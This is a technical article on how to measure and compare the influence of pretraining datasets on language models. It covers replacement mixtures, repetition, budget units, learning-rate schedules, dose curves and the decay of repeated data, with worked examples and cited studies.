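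Suppose only Z teaches the model anything about the target, perhaps because Z is the only source of chess games and the target measure is the loss on chess games. Suppose also that the avoidable part of that loss is $K e^{-u/0.05}$, so each further 5 percentage points of chess cuts it to 37 percent of its previous value. These numbers are invented. At a share of 5 percent, the approximation predicts an influence of $0.37K$, while the true value is $0.63K$. At 30 percent, it predicts $0.015K$, while the true value is almost exactly $K$, because the curve is nearly flat there and drops only near the end, like the one in the first section. The approximation also gets the trend between these two shares wrong, since its predicted influence falls as the share grows.

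The balance of influences is a partial check on whether a straight line describes the effect of removing a dataset. If the $m$ mixtures that each lack one dataset are averaged with weights $1-w_i$, the result is the original mixture. If the loss is convex in the shares, which is roughly what diminishing returns imply, the average loss of those mixtures is at least as high as the loss of the original. The weighted sum of the influences should then be zero or more, and it grows as the curve bends. A sum well above zero, relative to the seed noise, suggests that a straight line is a poor description, though repetition, which the formula ignores, can also produce such a sum.

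### Repeated text

So far we have assumed that the loss depends only on the shares, as if every dataset had an endless supply of new text. But without Pile-CC, a run of 40,000 steps draws 320,000 times from only 224,000 sequences, which is 1.43 passes. If the training program finishes one shuffled pass before starting the next, the model trains on 96,000 of the sequences twice. If it picks each sequence independently at random, about 24 percent never appear and others appear three times or more. Isonuma and Titov's formula is compatible with either procedure.

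Repeated text is usually less useful for training than new text, so some of the size effect returns. Removing the largest of the eight shuffled files would replace 96,000 new sequences with repeats of earlier ones, while removing the smallest would replace only 16,000. The larger file would probably score a little higher, although both contain the same kind of content. In the mixture with equal datasets, every retrained model makes 1.14 passes over its data, while the original makes one. This difference cannot favour one dataset's size over another's, but it may raise all eight influences.

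A developer can avoid repeating data by choosing a training budget that the smallest remainder can fill. For the unequal mixture this is 28,000 steps, and the model trained on all the datasets must use the same budget. The comparison for Pile-CC is then identical to the content part defined in the previous section, and the developer measures the other datasets' influence at 28,000 steps too. This requires an additional run on the full mixture, and the results describe models with 30 percent less training than the one the developer may care about.

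### Choosing the replacement

Nothing requires the remaining datasets to fill the gap in proportion to their size. If a filler R takes over the whole share of Z and everything else stays as it was, the first-order influence is

$$I_R(Z) \approx w\,(g_R - g)$$

where $g_R$ is the slope of the filler. Proportional filling is the special case in which R is a blend of the remaining datasets. With equal parts of the three sugars, replacing A entirely with B raises the sweetness by one third, and replacing it with C raises it by two thirds. The figure of one half from before lies between them.

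The differences could be large for text too. Pile-CC and OpenWebText2 both consist of web pages, so replacing one with new text from the other might barely change the model, but replacing Pile-CC with old books from Project Gutenberg might change it a lot. If a developer loses a publisher's licence and buys other text, as in the previous section, the right filler is the text they buy.

A chosen filler is less suitable for comparing many datasets, because someone else might choose a different filler and get different results. Proportional filling also makes comparison harder, because it replaces each dataset with a different mix. Most of what replaces Wikipedia is web text and news, and nearly a third comes from Pile-CC, which cannot be part of its own replacement. A random sample from a large reserve outside the mixture would give every dataset the same reference, but the scores would depend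 on what is in the reserve. Small samples would also vary by chance, so averaging over several draws would be better.

Nutrition researchers face the same choice when they hold a person's total calories fixed, because eating more of one food then means eating less of another. Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022), in *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, simulated diets whose effects on fasting blood sugar, in milligrams per decilitre, were known and chosen for illustration. A hundred calories of sugar raised blood sugar by 3.20 more than a hundred calories of protein did, but by only 1.75 more than the average of all other nutrients. Meat's effect was 0.16 above that of fish but 0.78 below the average of all other foods, so the sign of its relative effect depended on the comparison.

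Removing data under a fixed training budget always replaces one mixture with another, so the distinction Matlin and colleagues draw between removing data and replacing a mixture comes down to stating which replacement took place. "The influence of Pile-CC at 40,000 steps" is an incomplete description without that information. *Food Substitution Modeling Approaches* (Roosdorp, Fridén and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 statistical models of milk drinking and mortality, and similarly recommends that researchers state which substitution they are estimating, because estimating each one answers a different question.

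### Steps, examples, tokens and operations

A training budget can be fixed in steps, tokens or arithmetic operations. The choice hardly matters in Isonuma and Titov's pretraining experiments, because every batch holds the same number of tokens and the model is the same size in every run. Training for 40,000 steps therefore always uses about 328 million tokens and nearly the same number of arithmetic operations.

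The units come apart when examples differ in length, as they usually do in fine-tuning.

| Unit held fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Steps | Tokens, if batches hold different amounts of text |
| Examples | Tokens and operations, if examples differ in length |
| Tokens | Steps, if a batch holds a set number of examples |
| Operations | Tokens, if models or sequence lengths differ |

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DataEvolver* when testing a system that rewrites raw data into better training examples. Their main experiments fine-tuned models on equal numbers of raw and rewritten examples, either 1,000 or 5,000. But the rewritten answers could be longer, so a model trained on them might improve simply because it had more tokens to learn from. To check this, they sampled raw data until it matched the rewritten set's 1.5 million tokens.

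Models trained on the rewritten data still performed better. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the score was 52.1 percent with rewritten data and 39.3 percent with raw data. On an easy set of school science questions, accuracy was 98.4 percent with rewritten data and 86.5 percent with raw data. On a harder set, it was 92.2 and 89.0 percent. These scores are close to those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the runs with 5,000 examples, where the gap on the harder questions was 4.8 points instead of 3.2. Token count might explain some of the difference between those two gaps, but so might noise between runs. On the other two tests, token count explains almost none of the gain.

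Matching datasets by tokens can give them different numbers of training steps. Suppose, with invented lengths, that rewritten examples average 300 tokens and raw ones 100. The 1.5 million tokens then make up 5,000 rewritten examples or 15,000 raw ones. Deng and colleagues normally make two passes over the data and accumulate 16 examples before each update. On a single processor, this gives 625 updates for the rewritten data and 1,875 for the raw data. The model trained on raw data would be updated three times as often, which could help it or cause it to fit the training examples too closely. To equalise both tokens and steps, a developer would have to build batches with a set number of tokens instead of examples.

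Counting operations makes sense when a developer compares ways of spending money, because it includes computation that a token count leaves out. A method that chooses training data with an expensive search may beat random selection on the same number of tokens only because it used far more compute overall. Matlin and colleagues propose including the compute for indexing, scoring and trial runs in the total, and letting simpler methods use the same amount to train on more tokens or test more mixtures. This is a fair way to judge a method of choosing data, but it would be a confusing way to define a dataset's influence, since the result would depend on how much compute the developer had used to find the dataset.

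We also have to measure the shares in whichever unit we choose. A collection of short forum posts might supply half of a mixture's documents but only 5 percent of its tokens. In the formula above, $w/(1-w)$ is 1 if we count documents and 0.053 if we count tokens. If the budget is in tokens, only the second number reflects how much of the run the posts took up.

In simulations by Tomova and colleagues, mixing units reversed the sign of an effect. The estimated effect of meat compared with fish was +4.81 per 100 grams when they held the total weight of food fixed, close to the 5.15 they expected. When they measured foods in grams but held total calories fixed, the estimate was −0.94, and they could not work out what this meant. Roosdorp and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in real records of 1,063 elderly Swedish men. With mixed units, the men who drank the most ordinary milk appeared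 to have an 18 percent higher death rate than those who drank the least. With calories throughout, the difference was zero. Both estimates were very uncertain, with intervals of 0.95 to 1.48 and 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio of death rates, so the real data do not establish that the choice of unit caused a difference. The estimates for replacing ordinary milk with fermented milk hardly depended on the unit, which suggests that specifying the replacement food partly solves the problem.

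### Changing the length of the run

Fixing the total avoids the size confound, but it gives an answer for only one total. Some mixture experiments therefore vary the amount as well as the proportions. *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments* (2024) sets out a model for such data that goes back to the statisticians Greg Piepel and John Cornell in 1985. In its linear form, the expected response is

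$$E(y) = \sum_i \gamma_i^0 x_i + \sum_i \gamma_i^1 x_i A$$

where $x_i$ is the proportion of ingredient $i$, $A$ is the total amount, and the $\gamma$ terms are coefficients to estimate. The slope for ingredient $i$ is $\gamma_i^0 + \gamma_i^1 A$, which changes with the total. If we read $A$ as the training budget, a dataset can be better than its replacements in a short run and worse in a long one.

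The same paper gives an alternative that uses the amounts $a_i = x_i A$ directly:

$$E(y) = \alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$$

Removing an ingredient without replacing it now changes the response by $-\alpha_i a_i$. If all the ingredients are identical, this change is proportional to the amount removed, much as in drop-and-shrink retraining. If the other, identical ingredients make up the missing amount, the response does not change. A language model's loss is not linear in the amount of data, but the two calculations separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of which data is used.

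A *checkpoint*, a copy of the parameters saved during training, usually has a higher loss at step 28,000 of a 40,000-step run than the final model from a 28,000-step run. This is because the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, falls during training, and the longer run has not finished lowering it by step 28,000. Using checkpoints in place of separate shorter runs saves compute, but it usually overstates the loss at the smaller training budgets.

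Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction, since it contains a tiny part of the data. When the learning rate is high, the model makes fast progress but also keeps overshooting in directions that happen to suit the latest batch. When the rate falls, these errors become smaller and partly average out, and the loss drops. A widely used schedule follows half a cosine wave from the peak down to zero. Ignoring any warm-up at the start, the rate at step 28,000 of 40,000 is

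$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(0.7\pi)\right) \approx 0.21$$

of its peak. A finished run of 28,000 steps has a rate of zero at that point, and its parameters have settled.

Suppose a developer wants to separate size from content in a drop-and-shrink experiment and compares a finished run without Pile-CC with the original run's checkpoint at step 28,000. The checkpoint's loss is too high because its learning rate has not finished decaying, so Pile-CC appears less useful than it is. The opposite error occurs if the developer keeps the original schedule, stops the run without Pile-CC at step 28,000 and compares it with the finished original. Pile-CC then appears more useful than it is, because the run without it also missed the end of the schedule. A run without Wikipedia would stop at step 38,000, where the learning rate is already below 1 percent of its peak, so stopping early would affect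 its loss much less. Cutting schedules short therefore gives large datasets a further advantage.

Fixed-budget retraining avoids both errors if the two runs follow the same schedule to the end. Comparing two checkpoints from the same step of the same schedule is also fair, although the result describes unfinished models. To compare finished models at a shorter budget, the developer can train both checkpoints a little longer while lowering the learning rate to zero, as long as each run keeps its own mixture and the extra steps count towards the budget.

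## How can datasets of very different sizes be put on an equal footing?

A developer choosing training data for the next model often wants to compare candidate datasets before deciding what share of the mixture each will get. If one dataset is a hundred times as large as another, there are at least four ways to make the comparison fair. Each equalises something different, and they can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders.

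Suppose the candidates are a specialist dataset with 2 billion tokens of worked chemistry problems and a web dataset with 200 billion tokens. To follow them through the four designs we need a rule for what each is worth, so the numbers in this paragraph are invented. The model's score rises with the amount of useful text it has trained on, counted in billions of new web tokens. A chemistry token is worth three web tokens on the first pass, and each later pass is worth 20 percent less than the one before. After $p$ passes, the chemistry dataset has contributed

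$$6\,(1 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.8^{\,p-1}) = 30\,(1 - 0.8^{\,p})$$

which stays below 30 however long training lasts. The web dataset contributes 1 for every billion tokens of its first pass. We also assume that contributions from different datasets simply add up, although real datasets overlap.

### Equal samples

The simplest design is to draw a random sample with the same number of tokens from each dataset, train a new model on each sample with the same architecture and settings, and compare the scores. All the models train equally long on the same amount of text, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the content of the text.

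In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used this design to test a dataset they had built at IBM Research by filtering FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web pages. They drew three random samples of 350 billion tokens from each of seven datasets, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each sample, and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks. The last column below, which we calculated ourselves, gives the number of passes each dataset would need to fill a run of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models.

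| Dataset | Tokens (trillions) | Part used in each sample | Average score | Passes to fill 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 | 2.3% | 56.26 | 1.0 |
| GneissWeb | 9.8 | 3.6% | 58.40 | 1.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu-Score-2 | 5.4 | 6.5% | 57.36 | 2.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 9.2% | 61.36 | 3.9 |
| Dolma | 3 | 11.7% | 54.18 | 5.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 26.9% | 58.44 | 11.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.6 | 58.3% | 57.77 | 25.0 |

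The standard deviation between samples of the same dataset was at most 0.65 points, so the choice of documents explains little of the larger gaps between datasets. This check is weaker for RefinedWeb, because any two of its samples must share at least 100 billion tokens. GneissWeb and FineWeb-Edu score nearly the same, although GneissWeb has more than seven times as much text. DCLM-Baseline scores about 3 points higher than either.

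Emami Gohari and colleagues nevertheless present GneissWeb as the best of the *large* datasets, and put everything below 5 trillion tokens in a separate class. They reason that developers usually make only one pass or a few passes over their pretraining data, so a heavily filtered dataset may be too small. Samples of 350 billion tokens can't test this concern, because all seven datasets are large enough to supply them.

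The claim looks doubtful for DCLM-Baseline, which would need about four passes to fill 15 trillion tokens. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for exactly four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Their developers chose this because they had earlier found that repeating good text can work better than making one pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. The claim is stronger for FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb, which would need 11 passes or more.

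In the chemistry example, the samples can't be larger than 2 billion tokens. The chemistry model makes one full pass over its dataset, and the web model trains on 1 percent of the web dataset. Chemistry scores 6 and the web dataset scores 2, which is just the threefold advantage we assumed for each new token.

The smallest dataset therefore determines how long every model trains. A common rule of thumb, which Emami Gohari and colleagues also cite, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. By this rule, 2 billion tokens suit a model of only 100 million parameters, which would score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so the researcher would have to compare losses or use very easy tests. Making several passes over both samples would allow longer training, but an artificial shortage of text would then hold back the web model.

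### What a sample leaves out

A random sample keeps roughly the same proportions of good and bad text as the full dataset, but it loses much of the variety. Suppose 100 documents in the web dataset discuss an obscure topic. A 1 percent sample contains one of them on average, but has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37$ percent chance of containing none. If there are only 10 such documents, the chance of missing them all is 90 percent. The chemistry dataset keeps all its variety because it is used whole.

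The sample also leaves out 198 billion tokens of web text. This makes no difference during a run of 2 billion tokens, but in a longer run the chemistry model would have to train on the same text again, while the web model could continue on new text.

Sampling can also hide a dataset's faults, such as duplicated documents. If every document in a dataset has one exact copy, each document in a 2.3 percent sample has only about a 2.3 percent chance of appearing alongside its copy. The sample therefore looks almost free of duplicates, although training on the full dataset would use every document twice. Text that recurs thousands of times, such as a standard legal notice, still appears repeatedly in a small sample.

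Emami Gohari and colleagues cite earlier work that observed that the benefit of removing duplicates usually doesn't show up in short runs. They therefore tested this step with 350 billion tokens instead of the 35 billion they used for most of their trials. The model trained on deduplicated text finished at 57.39 percent, compared with 55.99 percent for the other model, and its lead was clearest after 260 billion tokens.

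This matters only if a developer has room for much more than 2 billion tokens of web text, because the experiment compares all of the chemistry dataset with a hundredth of the web dataset.

### Equal share

Another design adds each candidate to the same base mixture at the same share. The researcher trains one model per candidate, all for the same run length, and scales down the base mixture to make room. One more run on the unchanged mixture shows whether a candidate helps at all, but it is not needed to compare the candidates with each other. Every candidate displaces the same text, so the choice of replacement, which complicated the removal experiments in the previous section, does not affect the comparison.

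Developers usually run such trials near the end of training. They take a partly trained model, continue training it with the candidate dataset in the mixture, and lower the learning rate to zero, a step called *annealing*. The alternative is to train many small models from scratch, but these often can't do the tests that developers care about. *Zyda-2* (2024) notes that a model of 300 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens would still score at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Its developers instead annealed a 2.7-billion-parameter model on each dataset for about 40 billion tokens and got a much clearer signal.

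In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. The new dataset supplied 30 percent of those tokens and the default mixture the other 70 percent.

In this trial, each of our candidates would supply 12 billion tokens. The chemistry model makes six passes over its dataset, and the web model uses 6 percent of the web dataset. Chemistry contributes $30(1 - 0.8^6) \approx 22$ and the web dataset 12. Repetition alone has reduced chemistry's advantage from threefold to less than twofold. A share of 5 percent would avoid the repetition, because 5 percent of 40 billion tokens is 2 billion, the size of the chemistry dataset.

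*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes shorter trials called microanneals. Each trial combined a source of mathematical text with roughly the same amount of general text, so the source always made up about half of the mixture. The researchers could see results after fewer than 10 billion tokens, and found that even a small share of mathematical text could help.

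This recipe gives each source the same share of its run, but the length of the run still depends on the size of the source. The chemistry dataset would get a run of 4 billion tokens and the web dataset one of 400 billion, so size would again confound the comparison. The problem is smaller when all the sources are small, as they were here. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports microanneals of 5 to 10 billion tokens for the next generation, which limits the differences in length. It also reports tests of whole mixtures on 100 billion tokens.

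Trials late in training can also measure the effect of removing a dataset. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For the last part of training, they dropped the largest web collections, gave more weight to code and specialist sources, and reduced the share of more carefully filtered web text from 37 to 30 percent. They then repeated the experiment over the last 10 percent of training without the mathematical datasets.

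| Test | Original mixture throughout | Changed mixture with maths | Changed mixture without maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7 | 43.2 | 29.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 14.7 | 20.5 | 11.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.0 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Programming | 17.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |

Blakeney and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the mathematical datasets account for most of the mathematical knowledge and reasoning in both the original model and the improved one. All three models trained on the original mixture for the first 900 billion tokens, so even the model without maths at the end had already learned from mathematical text. The 17-point fall in reading comprehension is also hard to explain by a lack of maths. The text that replaced the maths may have caused some of the fall, or that run may have gone badly for other reasons, and a single score for each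 condition isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

The stage of training also affects the outcome of these trials. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) resumed a run after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps and continued each time for another 10,000 steps, raising the share of examples that a reference model had learned at a particular time by 10 percentage points. The later the run was resumed, the later the reference model had learned the most useful examples. To make room, the experiment reduced the share of examples that the reference model had learned early, which were no more informative than noise by then. Almost any candidate would look helpful if it replaced those examples, although the comparison between two candidates would still be fair.

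A model halfway through training that has already seen trillions of web tokens may have little left to learn from another web dataset and a lot to learn from chemistry. This is more relevant to a developer about to finish that model than to someone choosing data for a new one. The benefit of a dataset also depends on model size. Meta's researchers found that annealing on a small amount of high-quality code and maths improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0 percent on GSM8K, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

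### Fixed budget with repetition

A researcher can also fix the total amount of training and repeat any dataset that is too small to fill it. The comparison then reflects both the quality of the text and how much of it there is, because a dataset is at a disadvantage if it runs out of new text.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) turned this into a public competition for building training datasets. Participants choose one of five scales and either filter a pool of web text supplied by the organisers or mix data from any source. They then train a model with standard code and settings, and 53 tests measure the result. The current rules are in the project's code repository, mlfoundations' *DataComp-LM (DCLM)*. The training code can make several passes over a dataset. Participants who add a new source of data must record its origin, size and storage location.

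The scales give very different amounts of repetition for the two datasets in our example:

| Scale | Model parameters | Training tokens | Passes over chemistry | Passes over web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 14 | 0.14 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 28 | 0.28 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 69 | 0.69 |
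| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 138 | 1.38 |

At the 7B-1x scale, the web dataset contributes 138 and the chemistry dataset just under 30. Most of the 69 passes over the chemistry dataset add almost nothing. Which dataset contributes more depends on the budget, and at the smallest scale chemistry would still be ahead.

The fixed-budget result is consistent with the result from equal samples. A new chemistry token is still worth three web tokens, but there are only 2 billion chemistry tokens. That limited supply explains the fixed-budget result, which isn't evidence that the chemistry text is poor. It also means the chemistry text can't replace the web text.

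Participants who filter the supplied pool rarely face this shortage. The pool for the smallest scale has 137 billion tokens, so a filter that keeps 6 percent of it can fill the run without repetition. At the other scales, a little under 2 percent is enough. Very strict filters can therefore score well in the competition, even if they would leave too little text for a much longer run. The competition's own DCLM-Baseline dataset shows how much selection can raise scores at a fixed budget. The repository lists a core score of 42.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens of it, and 36.1 for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu.

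Those figures use the current scoring. In September 2025 the maintainers corrected the baselines used to calculate the averages, which lowered the DCLM-Baseline score from 44.1 to 42.0. They expect rankings to stay nearly the same, but comparing an old score with a new one could show a two-point difference that comes only from the correction.

### Dose curves

All three designs so far test one amount of each dataset. A dose curve tests several amounts, for example 0, 2, 4, 10 and 30 billion tokens, while the total length of the training run stays the same. The researcher plots the target measure against the amount and compares the whole curves. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, described in the first section, did this for toxicity by mixing increasing amounts of 4chan text into clean web text.

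In our example, each of the other designs amounts to reading the two curves at a single dose, either 2, 12 or 138 billion tokens. The curves cross at about 29 billion tokens. The chemistry dataset contributes more below that dose, and the web dataset contributes more above it.

The slopes determine how much of each dataset to use. A chemistry token is worth 1.23 web tokens on the fifth pass and 0.98 on the sixth, so with a budget of 138 billion tokens, the best mixture makes five passes over the chemistry dataset. These passes use 10 billion tokens and leave 128 billion for web text. The mixture is worth $20 + 128 = 148$ billion web tokens, compared with 138 billion for web text alone. Including the chemistry dataset therefore improves the mixture, even though it scores less than a quarter as high as web text in the fixed-budget comparison.

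Real curves can bend in ways that one dose would never reveal. Blakeney and colleagues varied how long they used their changed mixture at the end of training:

| Part of training with the changed mixture | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |

MMLU scores peak at 10 percent, while scores on school maths problems are still rising at 30 percent. The drop in MMLU is small and might be noise. If it is real, a test of only 10 and 30 percent would favour 10 on MMLU and 30 on the maths problems. The experiment also changes several sources at once, so the curves can't show how much each source contributed.

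The main drawback is the compute required, since every point on a curve normally needs its own training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced this by running ten experiments in one training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and replaced 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8 percent, with experimental text. Each experiment changed between 19 million and 1.5 billion tokens. They could test all ten on the same model because each experiment affected a narrow behaviour that could be measured separately.

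One experiment planted benchmark questions with their correct answers in the training data. The model's score rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared 4 times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times. Another experiment planted strings of rare tokens to measure memorisation, and going from 1 copy to 16 only doubled the measured privacy risk. The way an effect grows with repetition for one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how it grows for another.

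Bordt and Pawelczyk also reversed the usual procedure by choosing a target result first and then adjusting the amount of data to reach it. They added invented facts to the training data and checked every 1,000 steps how much probability the model assigned to them. An algorithm then raised or lowered how often the facts appeared in the remaining training data. By the end, the probability measure had reached 0.05, short of its target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions about those facts correctly.

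The method relies on the experiments not affecting one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by training existing models a little further on the experimental texts, and found negligible interactions among their ten experiments. But for some related benchmarks, training on the answers to one also affected another.

Relying on a single model would be a problem for whole datasets, because the model is trained on only one total amount of chemistry data and its web text affects nearly everything it can do. A developer could divide the chemistry dataset by topic, repeat each topic a different number of times and test the topics separately. But what the model learned about acids would probably help it with salts, so the curve of test performance against repetitions would be too flat. Measuring the web dataset's influence seems to require separate training runs.

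### Choosing between the designs

In the invented example, the four designs differ only in the amount of each dataset they use. Real experiments also differ in the starting model and the other text used in training, both of which affect a dataset's value, as Matlin and colleagues point out. An equal-samples experiment starts with an untrained model and uses no other data, while a late trial starts with a model that has already learned a great deal and mixes the candidate dataset with other text. The two experiments could therefore give different but correct answers even if each used 12 billion tokens of chemistry.

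The table assumes a 2-billion-token sample, a 30 percent share of a 40-billion-token trial and a fixed budget of 138 billion tokens. The contributions in the last column follow from the invented values.

| Design | Held constant | Left to vary | Question | Passes over chemistry and web | Ahead in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | Number of different tokens, run length, model | Fraction of each dataset used | Which dataset has the better text, token for token? | 1 and 0.01 | Chemistry, 6 to 2 |
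| Equal share | Base mixture, candidate's share, run length, starting model | Repetition, fraction of each dataset used | Which dataset should take this share of this mixture? | 6 and 0.06 | Chemistry, 22 to 12 |
| Fixed budget with repetition | Total training tokens, model, settings | Number of different tokens, repetition | Which dataset trains the better model on this budget? | 69 and 0.69 | Web, 138 to 30 |
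| Dose curves | Run length, model, settings | Amount of one dataset and of the text it displaces | How much of each dataset is worth using? | 0 to 69 and 0 to 0.69 | Chemistry below about 29 billion tokens, web above |

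## Does a comparison at one training budget hold at another?

In the chemistry example, the small specialist dataset beat the web dataset in a short run but lost in a long one, where the model had to train on the same chemistry text dozens of times. We made up the rate at which repeated text lost value, but researchers have measured it on real data. Their results help predict when the winner at one training budget will lose at another. Rankings can also change without repetition, because a larger model benefits from different text, because the training settings suit one dataset better, or by chance.

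### How fast repeated data loses value

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues describe each pool of data with two numbers: how useful it is at first, and how quickly repetition reduces that usefulness. They worked with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can make 30 or 40 passes over their data, far more than language models usually do.

They start from a common formula for a model's error $y$ after $n$ training samples:

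$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

Here $d$ is the error that remains however long training lasts, $a$ sets the scale, and $b$ is a negative number that measures how useful the pool is. Doubling the number of samples cuts the reducible part of the error by 12 percent if $b$ is −0.18, and by 7 percent if $b$ is −0.10.

Goyal and colleagues then assume that the exponent shrinks towards zero with every pass. On pass $j$ it is

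$$b_j = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(j-1)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the *half-life*, the number of further passes that halve the exponent. For a pool of $N$ samples, the error after $k$ passes is then

$$y_k = d + a\,N^{b_1} \cdot 2^{\,b_2} \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3} \cdots \left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

Each factor after $N^{b_1}$ is the improvement from one more pass. The second pass doubles the number of samples seen, the third multiplies it by 3/2, and so on. New data would also bring diminishing improvements, because each addition is a smaller fraction of what the model has already seen. Repetition shrinks the improvements further by weakening the exponent.

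To fit the formula, they ranked a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs by quality and trained separate models on each of the four best tenths for up to ten passes. The exponent was −0.18 for the top tenth, −0.10 for the fourth tenth and −0.14 for the web data overall. After four passes, the top tenth was less useful than the fourth tenth had been on the first pass. The poorer tenths had the shortest half-lives, so higher quality does not seem to make data lose its usefulness faster. But there is less good data, so a run of a given length has to repeat it more often.

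### A small good pool against a large ordinary one

Suppose a developer can train on a good pool of 10 million samples or a separate web pool of 400 million. We borrow the fitted exponents, −0.18 for the good pool and −0.14 for the web pool, and choose a half-life of four passes for the good pool. This half-life agrees with the finding about the fourth pass, since the good pool's exponent would be −0.107 on pass four and −0.09 on pass five. We count samples in millions and set $a = 1$ and $d = 0$.

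After one pass over the good pool, the error is $10^{-0.18} = 0.661$. The second pass doubles the number of samples seen, but its exponent is only $-0.18 \times 0.841 = -0.151$, so it multiplies the error by $2^{-0.151} = 0.900$, which gives 0.595.

| Samples seen (millions) | Passes over the good pool | Exponent on the latest pass | Error with the good pool | Error with the web pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
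| 10 | 1 | −0.180 | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| 20 | 2 | −0.151 | 0.595 | 0.657 |
| 40 | 4 | −0.107 | 0.548 | 0.597 |
| 80 | 8 | −0.054 | 0.521 | 0.541 |
| 120 | 12 | −0.027 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| 400 | 40 | nearly 0 | 0.509 | 0.432 |

Training on the good pool gives a lower error than training on the web pool for the first eleven passes, but a higher error on the twelfth. After that, more training on the good pool barely helps, while the error with the web pool keeps falling.

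A developer who waited until the twelfth pass to use web data would be switching too late. On the third pass, the good pool's exponent is −0.127, already weaker than the web pool's −0.14. If the developer makes two passes over the good pool and then trains on 80 million new web samples, the formula gives an error of 0.475 after 100 million samples, compared with about 0.52 for either pool alone. Repeating the better data therefore stops being the best next step long before the two single-pool runs reach the same error.

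Goyal and colleagues found that the ranking of two datasets reversed as the training budget grew. They compared an unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs with the tenth of it that a popular filter kept. In runs of 128 million samples, the filtered data gave 7.5 percent higher accuracy, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, or 35 passes over the filtered data, the unfiltered pool did better. The best fraction to keep also rose with the budget, from the top 10 percent for a run of 32 million samples to the top 30 percent for one of 640 million.

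Goyal and colleagues could predict such changes without training on the combined pools. Their rule averages the pools' exponents and lengthens each half-life in proportion to the total amount of data. The half-life lengthens because CLIP's training loss compares each image with the captions of other examples, so adding data creates new comparisons for the old examples. A language model's loss has no such comparisons, so the rule may not apply to language models. They also did not know whether the fitted numbers would hold for a pool a hundred times as large.

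### How much repetition can filtered text bear?

For language models, the usual reference on repeating data is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023). *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) summarises its finding as that a model can make four passes over its text before repetition helps much less than new text would. This assumes the new text is equally good. A developer who has kept only the best tenth of the web can get more new text only by accepting worse text, so a fifth pass over the good text may still be better.

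Fang and colleagues tested this choice with two datasets from the previous section. DCLM-Baseline is the 10 percent of RefinedWeb's documents that a small classifier scored highest, so ten passes over it take as many steps as one pass over the RefinedWeb text it came from. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The score is a normalised average over 22 tasks. We calculated the amounts of distinct text in the second column.

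| Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Different tokens (billions) | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

*Weight decay* pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. With the usual amount, ten passes instead of one lowered the model's score by 6.1 points on a scale of 100. With the best of the three amounts in each case, the drop was 2.7 points. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. Ten passes would then require slightly more than triple the weight decay. Doubling it worked better in their table, so the rule is only a rough guide.

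Fang and colleagues found that, with suitable weight decay, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb at compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude. They gave their larger runs more unique text, so even the largest made no more than ten passes. Goyal and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets reversed, but they kept the pool the same size as the budget grew, and the reversal came only at about 35 passes. Someone who owns one dataset and can't get more like it is in the situation Goyal and colleagues studied.

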